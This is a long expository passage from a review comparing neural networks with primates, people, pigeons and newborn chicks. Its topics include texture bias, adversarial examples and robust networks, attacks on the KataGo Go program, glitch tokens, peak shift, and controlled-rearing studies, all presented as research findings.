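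Changing the training images can reverse convolutional networks' preference for texture over shape, even though the preference had looked like a property of the architecture, which builds up its answer from small patches of the image. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and the same architecture then chose shape 81% of the time. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) varied the learning program. Other architectures and training goals had small effects, and the networks still chose texture most of the time. Blurring the training images, adding noise and changing their colours had a much larger effect, and together with less severe cropping produced networks that mostly chose shape.

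Those distortions give the network information missing from the labels, that a blurred cat is still a cat, without adding new photographs. One could count the distortions as part of the data or as a built-in preference of the learner, and the sorting into "data" and "program" depends on that choice.

Larger models are closer to people in how often they choose shape. The vision transformer in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) chose shape 87% of the time. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned Google's image generator Imagen into a classifier by testing which label best helped it reconstruct the picture. Imagen chose shape 99% of the time. Models that combine vision and language are less consistent. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) could shift how often one model chose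 shape between 49% and 72% by rewording the prompt. All of these models were trained on far more images than ResNet-50, so the figures don't separate the effect of the program from that of the data.

The test is also disputed because it forces a choice between two cues, so a network that uses both will appear biased towards the one it uses slightly more. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. They concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on the shapes of small parts of an object, and that networks with newer architectures and training methods depend on these shapes less. Under either interpretation, the difference from people was real in 2018 but depended heavily on how the networks were trained.

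### One task, different breaking points

The experiments described so far compare programs on photographs, where nobody knows the lowest possible error. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (Shen, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses an artificial task for which it can be calculated. In each problem, a network receives pairs of inputs and outputs produced by a hidden linear rule and has to predict the output for one more input. The rule changes with every problem, so the network has to infer it from the examples without changing its weights. The difficulty depends on d, the number of values in each input, and the network always receives 2d examples.

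The comparison covered 15 architectures with roughly similar numbers of weights, including transformers and spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do. The score is the share of the variation in the outputs that the network explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The table gives average scores after the longer of two training periods.

| Network | d = 25 | d = 30 | d = 40 | d = 50 |
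|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible predictor | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| Transformer | 0.991 | 0.386 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Spiking transformer (Spikformer) | 0.656 | 0.636 | 0.501 | 0.301 |
| Simple spiking network | 0.588 | 0.394 | 0.035 | not tested |
| New spiking network (DendriCL) | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.649 |

The transformer's score of 0.991 is slightly above the theoretical best, presumably because the researchers report each run's highest score during training. Its average at d = 30 covers six runs with different seeds, of which two reached about 0.98, one reached 0.315 and three learned nothing. The spiking transformer got worse gradually, and some other spiking designs failed even at d = 10.

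At d = 40 the examples contain enough information for a score of 0.965, and DendriCL reached 0.787 in an ordinary amount of computing time. Neither a statistical nor a computational limit can therefore explain why the transformer scored close to zero. DendriCL succeeds because its designers built a method for estimating linear rules into its units. The method keeps a running estimate of the hidden rule and corrects it after each example in proportion to the error. A transformer has to discover such a method during training.

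Shen and colleagues conclude that the transformer's failure is architectural, since training five times longer did not help at d = 40. That seems too strong, because the longer training raised its score at d = 25 from 0.58 to 0.991, and even more training might do the same at d = 40. The comparison also relies on the researchers' own simplified versions of the competing designs. These are failures to learn a task in the first place, under unchanged conditions. Only DendriCL was tested under a mismatch, in which the hidden rules had larger numbers than in training. With numbers five times as large, its score at d = 20 fell from 0.800 to 0.169. The built-in method that helped DendriCL learn also caused this weakness, because the size of its corrections was tuned to the training problems and stayed fixed afterwards.

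### Adversarial examples as predictive patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples come from the data. They argue that images contain patterns people hardly notice, which really do predict the category but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using these patterns, and an attacker can fool it by altering them. This explanation depends on particular patterns in particular datasets, whereas explanations based on concentration of measure depend on the geometry of the whole space of images.

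Their best-known evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a network trained on altered images with seemingly wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. A second experiment kept the training method but removed the fragile patterns from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and changed random images until the network's internal response to each one matched its response to a training photograph. The new images therefore contained mainly the patterns that this robust network used. An ordinary network trained on these images, without adversarial training, was considerably more resistant to attack than one trained on the original photographs.

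Several replies appeared in the online journal *Distill* in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real photographs. Some adversarial examples are therefore faults of a single network, and the account of Ilyas and colleagues covers only the rest. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn to classify from another network's ordinary mistakes, with no adversarial changes to the images. Those mistakes carry information about what the first network has learned, so the relabelling experiment may partly be a case of one network copying another.

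Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later tested whether the fragile patterns are useful to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. The patterns were much less useful to these networks than to ordinary classifiers. If the patterns were simply good information about the images, most learners should benefit from them. Their value seems to depend on the training goal, so vulnerability to them is probably not universal, even though the patterns are in the data.

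### Defending superhuman Go programs

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The most effective attack lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't react until the ring can't be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help during the games.

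Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the known attack to its training. A new attacker won 91% of games against the result.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn, over several rounds, so that each adapted to the other. A new attacker still won 81%.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from the beginning. An attacker that had adapted to it won 78%.

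The defended programs resisted attacks they had met before, but most of the successful new attacks were variants of the same ring. The vision transformer directly tested whether convolutional networks cause the error. Convolutional networks process a board in small neighbourhoods, so they might misjudge a large ring. The transformer made the same kind of error, so that explanation is at best incomplete. The transformer and convolutional programs both still learned from self-play, in which large rings rarely arise, and searched through future moves in a similar way.

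A program that learns from its own games also produces its own training data, so changing the architecture may change the data too, which makes this comparison less controlled than those with photographs. But people who are far weaker at Go can see that the ring is in danger, so the error is neither universal nor the result of a computational limit, even though it persisted through every change these researchers made to the program.

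### Words missing from the training text

Language models process text as tokens rather than as individual letters. Tokens are character sequences from a fixed vocabulary, which developers build before training from the sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. The model stores a list of numbers for each token. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them properly only if the token appears in the training text.

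If a model's vocabulary is built from different text than the model is trained on, some tokens may almost never appear in training. *SolidGoldMagikarp* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described several such tokens, now called glitch tokens, in OpenAI's models. One of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp", was the name of a Reddit user who had posted so often in a counting forum that the name became a token. The forum's posts were apparently missing from the text used to train the models. When people asked a model to repeat the name, it output an unrelated word such as "distribute", an evasion or an insult.

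Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect barely trained tokens from a model's weights, because the lists of numbers that represent these tokens are unusual and often very similar. They checked the candidates by asking the models to repeat them. They found barely trained tokens in every model they examined, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

Newer vocabularies have the same weakness. OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and many of its longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam and pornographic websites. Developers usually try to remove such text from training data. OpenAI used an extended version of that vocabulary for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Whether a token still causes errors depends on how often it appeared in the final training text.

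The model makes this error because the vocabulary replaces the name's letters with a token that training left almost untouched. It doesn't lack information or computing time, since repeating a name takes no knowledge of who it belongs to. Developers can prevent the error by building the vocabulary from the text that trains the model, or by removing tokens that hardly occur in that text. They can also do without such a vocabulary, as Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) did in *Byte Latent Transformer*, a model that reads text as individual bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, and training covers all of them except the 13 that never occur in valid UTF-8 text.

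## Worst-case image tests on brains, people and networks

People can usually still recognize the object in a photograph after a change that makes an ordinary network misidentify it. This is the best-known reason to think that adversarial examples are specific to networks, but the comparison is uneven because researchers can use a network's weights to find the worst change and can't do the same with a brain's wiring. To test brains more fairly, they build or choose a network that responds to images somewhat as the brain does, find the worst changes for that network, and show the altered images to an animal or a person.

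### Attacking single sites in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, did this with a macaque monkey. Two arrays of electrodes in its inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects, recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons. The researchers used 21 of these recording sites. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while keeping its eyes on one point.

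They started with a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet and added a layer to predict each site's response. On each of six days, they used this model to find the small change to a photograph that should alter a site's response most. They showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, counted the spikes, and retrained the whole model on the results before designing the next day's changes. The smallest changes had 2.7 times as much effect on the sixth day as on the second. Random noise had much less effect than the designed changes, which may be why earlier experiments had missed the sensitivity.

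The size of a change, ε, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the image, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73. When 50 people tried to spot changes of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%.

For a site with response r(x) to an image x, the normalised sensitivity is

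(1/σ) × the average over x of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|,

where the maximum covers every change δ up to length ε, and σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to different unaltered photographs. If responses to photographs typically vary by 40 spikes a second and the worst small change moves them by 60, the sensitivity is 1.5. Dividing by σ makes spikes comparable with the arbitrary numbers inside a network, so the researchers could compute the same measure for units in the last layer before a network's output.

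Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. One of these networks was also a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so its lower sensitivity than the ordinary network comes from adversarial training. The close match with the brain is less informative because it depends on the size of the image changes used in that training. Both robust networks were trained against changes of length 3, and training against larger changes would presumably have made their units even less sensitive.

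Neuroscientists have long described neurons in this part of the brain by the kinds of object they respond to most. Guo and colleagues took photographs from the category that each site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. On average over 17 sites, a change of length 4 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. With changes of length 10, the sites fired about 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for their preferred category. The altered photographs usually didn't look like the preferred category.

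The measured sensitivity of the monkey's sites is a lower bound, and the true value could be much higher. For the networks, the researchers could search the actual weights, and they kept the best of 100 searches for each unit. For the monkey, they searched a model that only approximates the sites, so they may have missed image changes with larger effects. They also counted a response as negative if it moved in the opposite direction from the model's prediction, because random variation in the spike counts would otherwise have looked like sensitivity. The measurements support the conclusion that these sites, all from one monkey, were at least as sensitive as the robust networks' units. They don't establish that the sites were less sensitive than the ordinary network's units, because searching a perfect model of the sites might turn up changes that close some of the tenfold gap.

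### From sensitive neurons to wrong decisions

A single neuron's response can change a great deal without changing what the animal recognises. Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 100 neurons, whose responses to photographs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing one neuron's response by 3 moves the average by 0.03, which is probably too little to affect the decision. If every neuron's response shifts by 0.5 in the same direction, the average also shifts by 0.5, which is five times its standard deviation.

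Guo and colleagues designed each change to affect a single site, so their results are compatible with a monkey that recognises everything correctly. They suggest two possible reasons why primates seem robust when their neurons are not. Recognition may be less robust than people assume, or the brain may correct the errors of single neurons, either by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage.

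Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) found in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* that image changes can also target a chosen combination of neurons. They recorded from three monkeys, typically at ten brain sites at a time, then fitted a model overnight and tested its image changes the next day. When they targeted a single site, its response rose sharply while the other sites changed little. One site that normally fired between 54 and 294 spikes a second averaged 514. When they targeted combinations, responses typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The model had predicted larger effects, so it was an imperfect copy of the brain. It also predicted that no single pattern would work when added to every photograph, so they designed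 a separate change for each one.

Someone who knew which combination an animal's decision depends on could in principle target it. But these experiments measured only neurons, not what the monkeys would have reported seeing. Yuan and colleagues had tested decisions in 2020, using a network fitted to neurons that respond to faces, and both monkeys and people shifted their judgements as predicted. However, the changes to the images had lengths of 21 to 43 and were clearly visible, as Guo and colleagues point out.

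### Three tests on people

Researchers can't record from enough of a healthy person's neurons to fit a model like this, so they have used networks to design images and tested whether the images have the same effect on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, flashed the images briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also let people look for as long as they liked. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design their images.

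The table gives the sizes of changes in brightness steps per colour value, with 255 steps from darkest to brightest. Most are upper limits on the change to any one value. In the last row, a total length of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps per value.

| Study | Change per colour value | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 steps | 63 or 71 milliseconds | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with a control change |
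| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | Up to 2 steps | Unlimited | 52% chose the image that networks favoured (guessing: 50%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, all sizes together | Up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps | Unlimited | About 53% to 57% chose that image (guessing: 50%) |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Typically about 20 steps | 200 milliseconds | About 90% of answers left the original category, and 60% reached a chosen target (guessing: 11%) |

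Elsayed and colleagues asked 38 people to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", for each photograph. They designed each change to the photographs to fool ten networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input in the way the human eye blurs the edges of a scene. As a control, they turned the changes upside down before adding them to the photographs. The flipped changes had nearly the same statistics, but they altered the answers of two test networks on under 1.5% of images, compared with 57% to 89% for the unflipped changes.

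People made more errors with the unflipped change than with the flipped one, so the errors didn't come only from a less clear picture. In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. The researchers had altered the picture towards one of the answers, with changes of up to 40 steps, and people chose that answer more often than chance.

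The estimate of 4 to 9 points comes from Veerabadran and colleagues, whose first experiment has the same design and group sizes, so it is probably the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. With unlimited time, people generally named these images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which need time to act, may protect people. They also note that people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to other changes that researchers can't find using networks without feedback.

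The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. About 390 people in each experiment saw two altered versions of the same photograph and had to choose, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Nothing in the original photograph favors either answer, so even a slight influence of the alteration can show up. In one experiment, the researchers altered the two versions towards different categories. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the less distorted picture.

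With changes of up to two steps, people chose as predicted in 52% of trials, and a network that wasn't used to design the images did so in 85.3%. Inattention can explain little of this gap, because if people were as sensitive as the network whenever they paid attention, they would have had to guess in about 94% of trials to produce the 52% result. People made relatively few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even with changes of up to 16 steps.

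Image changes produced by convolutional networks and by vision transformers both influenced people, with no reliable difference between the two (51.5% and 52.5%). Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks respond to some of the same statistical patterns in natural images, whatever their architecture. This fits the earlier view that adversarial changes alter patterns that actually predict the category. But the two networks had learned from the same photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence that any learner would respond to these patterns.

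### When a large effect is an error

Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects with image changes designed on robust networks. They recruited 119 people and used images from nine categories of animal, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. Changes of the same total size designed on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. Earlier tests had therefore underestimated people's sensitivity, partly because researchers had designed the changes on networks that weren't robust.

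Images had to be changed about twice as much for people to make as many errors as a robust network. The researchers designed the images using one network and tested them on another with a different random seed, which is fairer than testing a network on changes made from its own weights. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, which is some evidence, at least for these images, against the idea that people only need a little more time to recover.

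It is less clear that people were making a mistake, because the altered photographs often contain visible features of the target category. Guo and colleagues had noted, citing Tramèr and colleagues, that a change with a length above 20 can alter people's answers simply by pasting in another object. Somebody who then names the pasted object isn't wrong. The changes in this study were less crude. Blending in a photograph from the target category had no effect at the same length, and two unrelated photographs typically differ by a length of about 130. A length of about 9 was also enough to make about 10% of people's answers match the target.

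Still, if most people call an altered picture a frog, it may have become a picture of a frog, because researchers normally use people's judgements to decide what a photograph shows. Elsayed and colleagues could count their participants' answers as errors because people with more time gave the original answer. If people still give the new answer after a good look, the only reason to call it wrong is that the picture began as something else. The 90% figure shows how strongly a modest change can affect people, but some of those answers may have been reasonable.

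### Patterns that show no object

Researchers have also tested people on computer-generated images that show no recognisable object, such as stripes or coloured static, but that a network labels with high confidence as a baseball or a robin. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled such images and asked them to guess the labels. Given the network's label and a random one, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people still did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks use some of the same features.

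Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that doing better than chance is a low bar. Someone choosing at random from 48 labels for each of 48 images would match the network once on average, so a person with only two matches counts as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, and none of the 335 matched it on half of them.

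They then ran new experiments in which people chose among four labels for each image. The three alternatives to the network's label were picked to suit the image too. If the network called a pattern with a glowing orange curve a volcano, for example, the other choices might be a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance is 25%, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Agreement also fell to chance when Dujmović and colleagues made new static-like images to fool networks trained on ImageNet.

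The researchers chose competing labels to suit the image, which makes people more likely to disagree with the network. But the network chose its own label over these alternatives with more than 99% confidence. The most plausible reading of both studies is that people use colour and shape to rule out unlikely answers, while the network also relies on features that people ignore. People's agreement with the networks was no better for patterns that at least nine of ten networks named alike, so the networks probably agree with one another because of what they have in common as networks.

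Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss tiny changes because of the limits of their eyes, not because they recognise objects differently. That could explain some of the results with changes of one or two steps. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make errors when an object has an unusual colour or pose, which people can see clearly.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

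If people resemble adversarially trained networks, both should draw the boundaries between categories in similar places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust networks, two convolutional and two transformers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two networks confidently put in different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories, with no time limit.

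Each network matched people's answers on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority answer of the other participants matched 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over all four networks has to be about 50%, because whichever answer a person gives, one network in the pair agrees and the other doesn't. However, a network with the same boundaries as people would have matched their answers on most of its pictures, and none of the four did clearly better than the rest.

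The better measure comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs, because the researchers had selected pictures on which similar networks disagreed.

Recordings from monkeys' brains also suggest that robust networks have more in common with one another than with those brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares, image by image, how strongly two systems favour one answer over another. Robust networks trained in similar ways had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another but matched the monkeys' visual areas poorly.

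For small changes, however, robust networks seem to be better models of the brain than ordinary ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that in models of the human brain areas for faces, bodies and scenes, tiny worst-case changes to an image affected the responses in a brain-like way only if the underlying network was robust. The models were built from brain scans of people looking at photographs, and nobody knows how such changes would affect the scans themselves. Reznik and colleagues also cite work by Prince and colleagues (2026), who controlled neurons more strongly with adversarially trained networks than with ordinary ones. These findings are compatible with the disagreement over categories, because a network can correctly predict which small changes affect a brain and still misplace the boundaries between categories.

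### Whether brains share the weakness

Brains share this weakness, if it means that some well-chosen small changes to an image have much more effect than random changes of the same size. This is clear for neurons in monkeys and fairly clear for people's judgements. But brains seem to be much less susceptible than an ordinary network. Nobody has made a person confidently mistake a panda for a gibbon by making unnoticeable changes to a photograph, and the smallest changes that influenced people moved their choices by about two percentage points.

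The comparison with robust networks is closer and depends on the measure. Single sites in the monkey were slightly more sensitive than the networks' units, while people's answers were about half as sensitive as the networks' answers. Better models of the brain could raise both figures for primates, as they have before. Six days of refitting almost tripled the effect of the smallest changes on the monkey's neurons, and replacing an ordinary network with a robust one increased the effect on people from negligible to very large.

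Adversarial training on the same photographs removes much of the extreme sensitivity of ordinary networks, so that sensitivity is mostly specific to how they learn. Some of the remaining sensitivity could be universal, but finding it in both brains and robust networks doesn't prove that. These tests also don't show how much of the difference between people and networks comes from the brain's learning program and how much from its experience.

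## Animals, people and networks given the same training

Adults in image experiments have decades of visual experience, while the networks they are compared with have often seen only about a million photographs. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images a day, counting ten images a second and assuming that it sleeps half the time. At that rate, in three days it would see more images than ImageNet contains, and a twenty-year-old person would have seen about three billion. This difference in experience could by itself explain why people and networks make different errors.

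Researchers can rule out differences in experience by giving an animal or person the same training as a network. They have done this with very simple tasks, with newborn animals, and with invented tasks that are new to everyone. The two learners still differ in learning program and hardware, so an error that only one of them makes could come from either difference. But an error that both make can't depend on something that only one of them has.

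### Peak shift

In *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization*, Hanson (1959) gave pigeons food for pecking a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres (nm), but not when the light had a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560 nm. He then tested them on a range of wavelengths without giving any food. They pecked most at about 540 nm, a wavelength he had never rewarded. Pigeons trained only with the 550 nm light pecked most at 550 nm. Psychologists call this change in the most-pecked wavelength peak shift.

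The standard explanation, which *When time matters* attributes to Spence, is that a reward for one colour makes an animal more inclined to respond to similar colours, and a missing reward makes it less inclined. Suppose that both effects follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 nm, and that the missing reward has 60% of the strength of the reward. The tendency to respond to wavelength x is then

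exp(−(x − 550)²/200) − 0.6 exp(−(x − 560)²/200).

| Wavelength | Effect of reward | Effect of missing reward | Tendency to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 nm | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 547 nm | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 550 nm (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 555 nm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 560 nm (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The peak moves to about 547 nm. A bell curve is flat at its top, so moving slightly below 550 nm reduces the effect of the reward by almost nothing, while the effect of the missing reward keeps falling. The direction of the shift depends on the rounded top, not on the exact numbers. If both curves instead fell exponentially from a sharp point, and the negative one was weaker, the peak would stay at 550 nm.

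The explanation also predicts that the peak shouldn't move when there is an unrewarded cue on each side of the rewarded one, because the two negative curves balance. *When time matters* cites an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which people trained this way showed no shift.

Small networks show peak shift too. In *Artificial Neural Networks as Models of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (1998) found it in simple networks trained on tasks that animals had learned in earlier experiments. One layer of weights is enough to produce it. Suppose the network's inputs are colour detectors that each respond to a band of wavelengths, so 550 and 560 nm excite many of the same detectors. Suppose also that the similarity between the responses to two colours follows the bell curve used above. If gradient descent starts from zero weights and trains the network to output 1 for 550 nm and 0 for 560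 nm, the network learns to compute 1.58 times the bell curve centred on 550 nm minus 0.96 times the one centred on 560 nm. Its output peaks at 1.10 near 547 nm, although the highest training target was 1.

This also partly explains why Hanson's pigeons pecked more at their new peak than the other pigeons did at 550 nm. Simple subtraction would predict fewer pecks, because subtracting a second curve from the first can only lower it. The network's output does rise, because training has to strengthen the positive curve to make up for the negative one. The rise in pigeons was considerably larger than 10%, so something else probably contributed.

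*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* attributes the two curves to interactions between the brain's map of colours and centres for emotion such as the amygdala. Brains may produce the curves this way, but the networks show the same shift without an amygdala. In both pigeons and the networks, similar colours produce similar responses. A program that stored a separate answer for each wavelength it was trained on wouldn't show the shift, but it would also have no answer for 545 nm.

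It is debatable whether the pigeons are making a mistake. In training, they see only two lights, a rewarded one at 550 nm and an unrewarded one at 560 nm. If a pigeon's colour vision is imprecise, so that its impression of a light varies by about 10 nm, a light that looks like 550 nm has a 62% chance of being the rewarded one, and a light that looks like 540 nm has an 82% chance. Preferring the light that looks like 540 nm therefore makes sense in training. It becomes an error only in the test, when the pigeon is shown an actual 540 nm light.

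### The same training, different generalisations

People also show peak shift, but perhaps for a different reason. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* notes that it appears under conditions that make it hard to use a rule. When people can use a rule, some may still respond by similarity and respond most strongly to the rewarded colour, while others decide that "greener is better" and respond more strongly the greener the light gets. The average of the two groups then peaks slightly to the green side of the rewarded colour, although no individual's responses peak there. A shifted average is therefore weak evidence that people and pigeons generalise in the same way.

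An experiment with compound cues separates the two kinds of generalisation more clearly. The learner is trained to give one response to cue A or cue B alone, and the opposite response to A and B together. It also learns the right response to C and to D, but never sees them together during training. A learner that goes by similarity will then treat C and D together like C or D alone, while one that has learned the rule "pairs are the opposite of their parts" will give the opposite response. *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans* reports that people followed the rule, while rats and pigeons went by similarity.

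The training data fit both answers, so the species must differ in inductive bias. But the people were adults who had already encountered many rules, and the experiment doesn't show whether a person without that experience would have found this rule.

### Chicks and networks that grow up with one object

Newborn chicks come closer to having no earlier experience. They can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can control everything they see. In an experiment Justin Wood published in 2013, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a white chamber with two screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and stay near it, which biologists call imprinting.

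In the second week, one screen showed the chick's own object, usually from a new side, and the other showed an unfamiliar object. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports scores of 79% for the familiar view and 69% for new views, where guessing would give 50%. The task is difficult because turning one of these objects can change the image more than swapping it for the other.

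Researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded the view from a moving camera at the position of a chick's head, so that they could train networks on the same experience. The networks learned from this video without labels. Some learned to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same image and differently to other images. Others learned to respond similarly to frames less than a third of a second apart, which resembles how animals seem to learn from what they see in quick succession. To test a trained network, the researchers froze it and trained a linear classifier on its output to tell the two objects apart, using labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the twelfth.

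| Learner | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chicks, new views | – | 69% |
| Convolutional networks with 18 layers, five training methods | not given | 68.5% to 82.6% |
| Convolutional network with 10 layers, altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional network with 34 layers, altered copies | 76.1% | about 80% |
| Convolutional network with 4 layers, neighbouring frames | 52.5% | 77.2% |

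Vision transformers also learned the task. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) found that transformers trained on neighbouring frames matched or beat the chicks, but scored 7.3% below a convolutional network with the same training goal. A transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of the video scored 19.6% below the convolutional network. The gap fits the usual view that convolutional networks benefit from a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related, which transformers have to learn.

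The networks' scores are inflated because the linear classifier had labeled views of both objects from many sides. The chicks had no labels and had not seen the second object before the test. The 34-layer network scored 76.1% without having learned anything in the chamber, which is more than the chicks' 69%, so much of each network's score must come from the architecture and the labels.

Pandey and colleagues also ran a fairer test in the 2023 study. They attached a second network to a trained transformer and taught it to reconstruct images of the one familiar object, again without labels. They counted as the transformer's choice whichever test object it reconstructed with less error. The transformer chose correctly 62.1% of the time, clearly better than guessing but less often than the chicks.

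The amount of data isn't quite equal either. The networks trained on up to 80,000 images, compared with roughly three million in a chick's first week, but they went through those images 100 times, for a total of up to eight million presentations. An earlier comparison, Lee, Pak and Wood (2021), *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*, was less equal still, because its networks trained on both objects from all 12 ranges of view.

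With those reservations, the studies refute the common claim that networks need thousands of different objects to learn what a newborn learns from one. They are less informative about errors, though Pandey and colleagues checked in 2024 whether the same views were hard for chicks and networks. Except for the smallest transformer, networks trained on neighbouring frames matched the average chick's pattern of scores over the 12 ranges about as well as individual chicks did. This suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in the views themselves. Some views of one object look like the other object, and any learner with this experience might confuse them.

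A better test would use rearing conditions that make chicks fail. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also have trouble when the object they are raised with moves too fast or jerkily. A network that learns from altered copies of single images doesn't use the order of the frames, so jerky motion shouldn't affect it as long as the images are the same. A network trained on neighbouring frames could well have the same trouble as the chicks. If it does, the error comes from learning from how images change over time, regardless of what the learner is made of.

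Networks do fail when their experience is too narrow. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), transformers grouped objects by colour at first, then by shape after training on what a simulated chick saw as it moved around freely. The preference for shape didn't develop when the researchers restricted where the chick could move or look. The preference for texture over shape in networks trained on ImageNet similarly depended on their training.

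### How far evolution counts as earlier training

A newly hatched chick hasn't seen an object, but its ancestors' successes and failures shaped its genes, and its visual system was active before it hatched. One can count these influences as part of the learning program or as earlier training.

The 34-layer network's architecture alone contributed 16 percentage points more than the 10-layer network's, but learning in the chamber added only about 4 points, compared with 29 for the smaller network. Built-in structure and experience can substitute for each other, at least on this task, so a good score doesn't show which one a learner relied on. Wood concluded in 2013 that newborn brains contain powerful machinery for recognising objects. He and his co-authors withdrew that conclusion in the 2024 study because networks without such machinery could learn the task from the same views, though they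 can't rule out that chicks have it.

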